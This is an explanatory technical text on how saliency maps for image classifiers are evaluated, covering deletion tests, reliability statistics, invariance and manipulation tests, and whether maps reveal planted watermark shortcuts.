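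Rong and colleagues tested whether this happens with real photographs by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that showed which pixels a method had selected. When the masks came from one version of integrated gradients, the network classified almost 80% of the test masks correctly, compared with 85% for complete photographs.

Their remedy is to make the gaps hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise:

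missing pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, a computer solves their equations together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least important first. In the second test, accuracy should stay high if the map is good. They ran both tests with and without retraining. The table shows the correlations between the resulting rankings.

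| Rankings compared | Average colour | Fill from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained vs not, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained vs not, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the rankings of methods from the two removal orders did not agree at all. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining and called their test remove and debias (ROAD). This cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and it means the test again uses the network that the map is supposed to explain.

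The choice of fill also changed how the methods ranked. In the test that removed the most important pixels first, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods with the average colour but first with the new fill, where VarGrad ranked last. Greater consistency between the two removal orders does not prove that the new ranking is correct, because both orders could share a bias. Smooth maps tend to score better under ROAD, as they do under ROAR. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

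### How reliable the scores are

A test that recommends one method for a particular photograph should usually recommend it for the next one too. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked this with a statistic from psychological testing. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the methods, and measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

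α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. For four attribution methods and an edge detector on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the highest alpha for any version of the test was 0.48. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, the highest was 0.37. The average scores over all the images were very precise, but they give little guidance about which map to trust for a single image.

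The ranking of the methods also depended on the details of the test. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradient × input ranked best if they filled the gaps with the average colour, and DeepSHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT, ranked best if they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best. It gives plain areas a low rank, and filling a plain area with one colour removes little that the network needs. They tested only one small network, and they present the results as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as an estimate of how often they are.

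Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, ran a broader comparison with nine attribution methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They added three dummy maps: random numbers, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. None of the six faithfulness measures they tested consistently ranked all three dummies near the bottom. One version of the deletion test removes individual pixels, and its rankings for two different fill colours sometimes had a correlation below 0.2. For a version that removes square patches, the correlations were above 0.85. But with a ResNet-50, even the patch version gave the random map a good rank.

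Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from experiments across methods and measures that existing evaluations do not compare maps fairly or meaningfully, because each makes its own hidden assumptions. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use a test that removes no pixels. They join four photographs into a mosaic and check whether the map's positive values fall on the photographs that show the chosen class. This test also assumes that the evidence the network uses for a class lies mainly in the photographs with that label.

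### The breast MRI comparison

The choice of fill matters in medical imaging too. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches by filling them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculations and is not possible in an ordinary convolutional network. The table gives deletion scores for three of the seven methods and for a random order, where lower is better.

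| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as a random order, with HiResCAM slightly worse. The black and white values lay outside the range of the real scans, so the patches probably disturbed the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, Grad-CAM was clearly better than random, and so was Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. The two tied over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117).

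The ranking also depended on whether the maps were for a particular class. Some transformer methods give the same map for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes to make them comparable. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst in that comparison and not far from random, so part of its earlier advantage came from using class-specific maps. Poolpol and colleagues say the size of the removed regions can also affect such tests, but they did not vary it. The model classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, and the order of the methods may differ for a stronger model.

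### What a deletion score can establish

A deletion curve made without retraining tests the same network that the map is supposed to explain. It measures how the network's output changes as pixels in one image are replaced in one order with one fill. It does not directly measure sensitivity or contribution, so a gradient map can describe the network's derivatives exactly and still score poorly.

A deletion test is most informative when it has a suitable control. Random pixels are a weak control for a map that marks a compact region, because a randomly placed rectangle can also easily score better than random pixels. It is fairer to compare the highlighted region with gaps of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. If the output falls much further when the gap covers the highlighted region, and does so with several different fills, the network probably depends on something there, since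 the gap's shape or one unlucky fill colour is unlikely to explain the difference.

This evidence is good enough to check a specific suspicion about a photograph, but it is much weaker support for ranking methods, especially when their scores are close. Tomsett and colleagues advise developers to use several measures and look for the causes of disagreement, and Stassin and colleagues recommend repeating the tests with several fills. If a map does no better than its controls in any of these tests, there is little reason to use it to predict the effect of removing part of the image.

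## Whether the map stays the same when the model's answers do

In the randomization test, researchers destroy a network's answers and check whether the map changes. They have also run the reverse test, changing something that doesn't affect the answers and checking whether the map stays the same. If the map changes, part of it depends on something other than the answers.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the numbers that stand for black and white. A network can use 0 for black and 1 for white, or −1 for black and 0 for white. To convert a network from one encoding to the other, they add a constant *m* to every input and cancel it in the biases of the first layer. A neuron in that layer computes w · x + b before its ReLU. With the input x + m and the bias b − w · m, it computes

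w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

The later layers therefore receive the same numbers as before, and the output is the same for every picture.

The table shows the effect on a linear model, for a picture with one white pixel and one black one. Here *m* is −1 for both pixels, so the new bias is 2 + 1 = 3.

| Encoding | Pixel values | Score formula | Score | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
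| Black 0, white 1 | (1, 0) | 2x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Black −1, white 0 | (0, −1) | 2x₁ + x₂ + 3 | 2 | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |

The gradient stays the same because a constant doesn't affect rates of change. Gradient × input assigns the whole score to the white pixel in the first encoding and none of it in the second.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a fully connected network that classified 98.3% of handwritten digits correctly in either encoding. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for both versions, while gradient × input and LRP maps changed. Integrated gradients maps changed with a baseline of zeros, but not with a baseline filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. SmoothGrad maps changed only when the maps from the method it was applied to did.

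Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that a fixed zero baseline makes the test unfair, because the baseline should shift with the data. If both the image and the baseline move by *m*, the difference between them stays the same, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and so do the derivatives along the path. In the linear example, a black baseline is (0, 0) in the first encoding and (−1, −1) in the second, and integrated gradients gives (2, 0) both times. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same uniform amount as the digits, integrated gradients produced the original map again.

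This is a good defence of integrated gradients. A baseline of zeros is a black picture in one encoding and a white picture in the other, so the failed test compared maps with two different baselines. The defence doesn't help gradient × input, which has no baseline to adjust and whose implicit reference point changes whenever the preprocessing does.

Kindermans and colleagues also added a fixed pattern, a drawing of a cat, to the digit images, and the cat appeared in several methods' maps. It appeared even with integrated gradients using the lowest pixel value as the baseline, because that baseline is a uniform image, while the original black image had become a picture of a cat. The demonstration needs a fully connected first layer, because an ordinary convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position and could not cancel a pattern. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a viewer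 would notice a cat on top of a digit, but a similar fault would be harder to spot in a model for sound or text.

### Adding the same amount to every class score

The class scores can also change without affecting the answer, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show. Let g(x) be any function of the image, and add it to the score of every class. The softmax then gives

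exp(S₁ + g) / Σ exp(Sₖ + g) = exp(g) exp(S₁) / [exp(g) Σ exp(Sₖ)] = exp(S₁) / Σ exp(Sₖ)

The probabilities are the same for every image, but the gradient of each score is now its old gradient plus the gradient of *g*. Since *g* can be any function, its gradient at a given image can be any list of numbers, and so can each score's new gradient.

For example, suppose the cat score is 3x₁ and the dog score is x₂. At (1, 1) the scores are 3 and 1, and the probability of "cat" is 0.88. Adding 10x₂ to both raises the scores to 13 and 11 and leaves the probability unchanged. But the gradient of the cat score changes from (3, 0) to (3, 10), so the second pixel now dominates the map.

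The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does nothing to prevent a shared term like this. This is a disadvantage of computing the map from scores, as Simonyan and colleagues did. The derivative of the probability does not depend on *g*, but it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. The gradient of the difference between two class scores avoids both problems, and in the example it is (3, −1) before and after the change. It shows why the network favours "cat" over "dog", but someone has to choose the rival class.

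*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem by applying Grad-CAM to a deliberately altered VGG19. The maps based on scores were badly distorted, while the maps based on probabilities did not change. It is unclear how large the shared term is in ordinary networks. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared scores with probabilities and found that neither was better for all methods. Methods based on class activation maps did better with probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better with scores, and the results for gradient methods fluctuated.

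The shared term can also distort deletion tests that record the drop in a score. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the drop in probability or accuracy instead.

### Why gradient maps still outline objects

The gradient of a score often falls on the object, which is surprising if the gradient can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. They treat exp(score) as proportional to the probability of seeing that image together with that class, and Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax. On this view, the gradient of the cat score shows which pixel changes would make the picture more typical of cats. If the implicit model resembles the distribution of real photographs, these changes should follow the shape of the animal. Adding *g* changes the implicit model but not the classification.

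They tested the idea with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The gradient maps became clearer when one training penalty brought the implicit model closer to the real images, and noisier when another pushed it further away. Both penalties lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% with the first and to 74.9% with the second.

They also removed the pixels that the maps ranked lowest. The clearer maps, though made from a different network, were better than the original network's own gradient maps at identifying pixels that the original network did not need. This suggests that maps can score well on this test partly by reflecting general knowledge of where objects are.

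The explanation is plausible but not established. The first penalty also limits the size of the gradients, and a penalty on gradient size alone worked about as well, so the clearer maps may simply come from a smoother network. The implicit model of the original ResNet-18 assigned higher probability to noisy images than to real ones, so it matched real photographs poorly. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that they don't know why ordinary training would produce a good match, and they advise against using gradients of scores to explain classifications.

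### Small changes to the image

A map can also change when the network stays the same and the image changes too little for a person to notice. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they raised or lowered each pixel value at random by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network's labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2%, so part of the ranking survived, as did the overall shape of the maps.

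Changes chosen to disturb the map had a much larger effect. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but it was still vulnerable. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a barely visible change could even give a photograph of a dog nearly the same map as a photograph of a cat. They tested six methods on a VGG-16, with 100 photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the class probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001.

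Methods that don't use derivatives can be unstable too. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added ordinary random noise to handwritten digits. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but some occlusion maps changed dramatically.

For gradient maps, the cause is the curvature of the function that the network computes. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values, as in max-pooling:

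| Pixel values | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.51 | (1, 0) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) |

Each pixel has changed by only 0.01 and the score is the same, but all the importance has moved from one pixel to the other. On a graph with one pixel on each axis, the images with a score of 0.51 lie on two straight lines that meet at a right angle. The gradient is perpendicular to these lines, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. A ReLU network has many such corners. Sarpong and Commey describe its prediction as piecewise linear and its gradient map as piecewise constant, so the map can change abruptly at a corner even though the prediction is continuous there.

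Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on the change for networks without sharp corners. If the gradient is scaled to a length of 1, then between two images with the same output

change in gradient ≤ largest curvature × distance between the images

The distance here is measured along the surface of images with that output, and can be much longer than the straight-line distance. Replacing each ReLU with a rounded version, (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βx)), only when computing the map reduces the curvature. In the two-pixel example, β = 1 gives a gradient very close to (0.5, 0.5) at both images. Maps computed this way were considerably harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needs a separate pass for every noisy copy.

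Ghorbani and colleagues stress that an unstable map isn't necessarily wrong. In the two-pixel example, each gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to its own image, and the instability is in the network. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the first map that the second pixel is unimportant to the classifier.

### Training for steadier maps

If the instability is in the network, a different kind of training might reduce it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing step. The extra step blurs the feature maps after the first block of layers, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. They used Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and measured four properties of the maps on 1,000 test images per dataset:

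- **Sparsity**, by the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal importance and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it.
- **Stability under noise**, by the structural similarity between the maps of an image and a noisy copy.
- **Stability relative to the output**, by dividing the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores. The result is the largest such ratio among nearby images with the same label, so lower is better.
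- **Faithfulness**, by the ROAD deletion test, where higher is better.

The table gives the results for gradient maps, along with each network's accuracy on unaltered images. It leaves out stability under noise, which Bhusal and colleagues report as curves.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output ratio | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
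| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | With smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | With smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

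Adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier under noise, and smoothing made them steadier still. But adversarial training worsened the output ratio on all three datasets, and smoothing only partly reversed this. The ratio may exaggerate the problem, because adversarial training is meant to make the output react less to small changes, which shrinks the ratio's denominator. A sparse map also has many values near zero, where even a tiny change is large in relative terms.

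Faithfulness mostly stayed about the same or improved, though for integrated gradients on Fashion MNIST it fell from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.28 with smoothing. The larger drawback was lower accuracy, especially on Imagenette, where the smoothed network made about nine times as many errors as the ordinary one.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 with maps from the ordinary networks and 3.14 with maps from the smoothed ones. The clearer maps from the smoothed networks increased the students' trust, even though those networks make about twice as many errors on these datasets.

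*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains a classifier by rewarding it for saliency maps that move with the image when the image is geometrically transformed. The aim is to make the classifier rely on the same evidence before and after the transformation.

### Whether a steadier map is a truer one

Stability alone is easy to achieve. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the most stable map is one that never changes, which explains nothing. They therefore also measure how well a map predicts the effect of changing the image:

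infidelity = average of [I · Φ − (S(x) − S(x − I))]²

Here Φ is the map, *I* is the amount subtracted from each pixel, and I · Φ is the drop in score that the map predicts. The table uses this formula to compare the gradient with a smoothed map of (0.5, 0.5) in the larger-of-two-pixels example at (0.51, 0.50).

| Pixels darkened by 0.1 | Actual drop | Predicted by gradient | Predicted by smoothed map |
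|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The infidelity is 0.0027 for the gradient and 0.0014 for the smoothed map, so the steadier map is also more accurate. But if the pixels darken by only 0.001, the gradient predicts all three drops exactly and the smoothed map gets two of them wrong. Which map is more accurate therefore depends on how much the pixels change.

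Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improved both stability and fidelity in most of their tests, but that too much smoothing harms fidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, also concludes that stability and fidelity can conflict but don't have to. The measured effect of smoothing also depends on the test. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths maps by approximating the median over noisy copies of an image. This slightly lowered some methods' scores on standard deletion and insertion tests, but clearly raised scores on versions designed to allow for noise.

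Retraining a network can make its saliency maps steadier, but the new maps describe the retrained network, not the original. If the original's output depends on fine detail, a faithful gradient map of it will be unsteady.

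## Planted watermarks: can a map reveal what a model wrongly relies on?

A main reason to make a saliency map is to find shortcut features, such as a watermark that is correlated with the label in the training photographs but not elsewhere. A network that relies on a shortcut can do well on test images from the same collection and fail on others. Researchers can test whether saliency maps reveal shortcuts by planting one in the training images, confirming that the network has learned it, and checking whether the maps show it.

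### The tag on the horses

The best-known success involved a shortcut that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises an image by statistics of its local features. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses accurately. But in some photographs, the network's LRP maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector maps marked the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

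Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the photographs. This greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits showed that the classifier depended on the tag the map had highlighted.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour a Clever Hans effect. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces.

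Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically, using a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse images fell into four groups. One group marked a horse and rider, another marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

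The analysis also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs' borders. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

### Averaging many maps

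Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that this kind of grouping depends mainly on where the maps are bright, so a watermark that appears in different corners would produce several groups, much as the horse tag produced two. Hinns and Martens group by content instead. A separate program finds named parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". They average the map's values within each part, take the absolute value of the result and rank the parts. They then average over many images.

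To test whether a map can reveal what a model wrongly relies on, researchers trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. They varied the share of zebras with a watermark and made LRP maps for watermarked test images. Once the share reached about 15%, the watermark clearly stood out in the averaged maps. The effect on accuracy was still small at 25%, when the difference between clean and watermarked test images was only 3.6 percentage points. When every zebra in the training set had a watermark, the difference reached 50 points, because the network classified every clean image as a horse.

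The method therefore detected the shortcut while the network was still mostly using real features of the animals. But Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of 12 parts to look for, and a user who did not suspect a watermark might have left it off.

### Four planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether maps expose four kinds of fault.

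| Fault | How they planted it | Did the maps expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Mostly yes |
| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the labels in the bird and dog training set | No |
| Random weights | Reset the layers of a VGG-16, starting at the output | Only with some methods |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other images | Not to the eye |

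For the background fault, they first confirmed that the network had learned the shortcut. When shown only skies and bamboo forests, it gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time. They then compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods, but below 0.08 for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. On a looser standard, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, every method scored at least 0.78 and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98, so the choice of standard evidently matters a lot. These scores come only from the biased network, so they do not show whether a network that ignored the background would have scored lower.

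Wrong labels barely changed the maps. When a training image had a swapped label, its map had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99 with the map from a network trained with the correct label. On images of clothes, gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had an SSIM of 0.70 with maps from a network trained on clothes. A viewer would see a shirt in both, although the rank correlation between them was almost zero.

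The 54 people who rated dog-breed classifiers with random weights also rated classifiers with the other faults. On a scale from 1 (definitely not ready to sell) to 5 (definitely ready), the median ratings for a sound classifier were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a classifier that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. They rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because its answers were wrong. This clue is missing when a classifier relies on a shortcut, because its answers are usually right. The participants could also judge the predicted breeds without the maps, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people might use the maps more for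 tasks they know less about.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

The background test assumes that someone knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps also help people who don't. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

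To check whether a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the signal's class. They considered a network to be relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should score much higher for the network that relies on the tag.

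| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: normal | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

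Most of the differences are small, and for gradient maps of dogs the normal network scored higher. A tester who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound network was faulty. Part of the similarity between the map and the ideal may come from areas that are blank in both. But this affects both networks, so a highlighted tag is still not a reliable sign of a fault.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two networks' maps of untagged images, to imitate a tester who never sees the tag. For hands, the SSIM was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. A value below 0.4 means weak similarity, but the tester can't use it as a warning, because they have no normal network for comparison and noisy maps from two sound networks can also differ. A faithful map of an untagged image cannot mark a tag that isn't there. Lapuschkin and colleagues could find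 a tag they had not suspected because it appeared in some of the photographs they inspected.

The blurred background was the hardest signal to find. None of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on it, even when the researchers knew it was there.

In a study with 200 people, some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. All participants rated classifiers from 1 to 5 using SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or no explanation. Among those who were not warned, the median rating for a network with a shortcut was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. The maps made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 is only neutral. A warning did not lower the SmoothGrad rating further. The median was 2 only when participants had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, such as "tag".

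*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The paper proposes a single way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

### The same watermark in three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, challenge the horse example. A map might mark a watermark because the model has learned to use it, or only because it is bright and has sharp edges. To separate these explanations, they made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the "confounded" version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark across the upper part. In the "balanced" version, half of the photographs of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about which animal was shown. The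 third version had no watermarks.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had learned the shortcut, because they did much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. The balanced networks did equally well on every test set.

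Clark and colleagues then made maps of each test photograph with and without the watermark, took absolute values, and calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

RIW = (average importance of the watermark's pixels) / (average importance of all pixels)

The watermark covers 1,983 of the image's 16,384 pixels, or about 12%. An RIW of 1 means the watermark receives 12% of the total importance, and an RIW of 2 means it receives 24%. The table shows the average RIW for watermarked cats. The values for dogs were slightly lower.

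| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolutional network | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

All the methods except the deconvolutional network gave the watermark roughly twice the average importance or more, whatever the classifier had learned. Even an edge detector had an RIW of 1.79. For the same cats without the watermark, the methods' RIW was between 0.99 and 1.24.

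A statistical model estimated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced images explained only 2% or 3%. The confounded networks had a higher RIW on average, but the values overlapped so much that a single map gives almost no information about which kind of network produced it.

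The highest values came from networks that had never seen a watermark, so novelty may play a part. Clark and colleagues do not completely rule this out, but they conclude that the main cause is salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image.

### Inverting the colours

A bright watermark has both high pixel values and sharp edges. To find out which matters more, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 0 for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but some maps changed dramatically. With Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, adding the watermark now lowered its relative importance, as it did with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. With the deconvolutional network and the αβ rule, adding the watermark still raised its importance.

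Much of this follows from how the methods treat zero. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and a derivative of 2, so gradient × input gives 1.8. In the inverted encoding, a network that computes the same function receives 0.1 and has a derivative of −2, so the product is −0.2. The pixel's importance, in absolute value, has fallen to a ninth of what it was. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP have the same weakness when the baseline is all zeros. A plain gradient map in absolute value would not change.

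The inversion therefore confirms a known fault in methods that measure importance relative to zero, and shows that this fault can determine whether a watermark stands out. It is less clear why the two LRP rules moved in opposite directions, since both use the pixel values.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Every method except the deconvolutional network gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training. Multiplying by the input would also have this effect.

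### How far the conclusion reaches

Clark and colleagues' results support the claim that, with these five methods, a high absolute value on a watermark is poor evidence that the watermark predicts the label. This is narrower than their own description of the maps as largely independent of the model.

The choice of methods matters, and the study leaves out plain gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion. Of the methods it tests, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and the ε rule all depend directly on pixel values, and the deconvolutional network partly reconstructs the photograph, so earlier work gave reasons to expect the image to dominate these maps. Occlusion might separate the networks better, because it would measure how much the watermark affects the score, and the confounded networks' accuracy depends strongly on where the watermarks are.

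Taking absolute values also discards the signs. Those signs might distinguish a network that treats the whole watermark as evidence for "dog" from one that gives its pixels mixed signs. Hinns and Martens average the signed values within each part before taking the absolute value, which may help explain why their watermark stood out more as the shortcut became more common in training. They used LRP's basic rule, a close relative of the ε rule. But they did not test a network trained with equally many watermarks on both animals, so their experiment does not show that signed averages would pass the harder test.

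The watermark may also have affected networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on the confounded set, where most of the watermarks are on dogs. This suggests that the watermark pushed their scores towards "cat". If so, a faithful map of these networks should give the watermark some importance. A large effect of the watermark's presence on a map is not a fault in itself either, because a map can only mark a watermark that is in the picture.

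Salience doesn't fully explain the maps of the horse photographs. The tag was equally visible to both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifiers, but only the Fisher vector maps concentrated on it. The comparison is weak because the two classifiers were very different and the tag was probably less prominent than Clark and colleagues' watermark, but it does show that a visible mark need not dominate every LRP map.

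### Must an important feature predict the label?

The disagreement about the balanced networks is more basic. Half of their training images had a watermark, which lightened the picture beneath it. A network could classify images more accurately by detecting the watermark and cancelling its effect, as the model in the earlier example cancels the shadow. The watermark would then be a suppressor variable.

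Clark and colleagues, like Haufe and colleagues before them, hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They argue that people use maps to find shortcuts, and a feature without that association cannot be a shortcut. The balanced networks worked equally well with and without watermarks, so an engineer who saw the watermark highlighted and tried to repair the network might make it worse. Clark and colleagues add that deletion tests give higher scores to methods that mark suppressors, so a good deletion score does not show that a method can find shortcuts.

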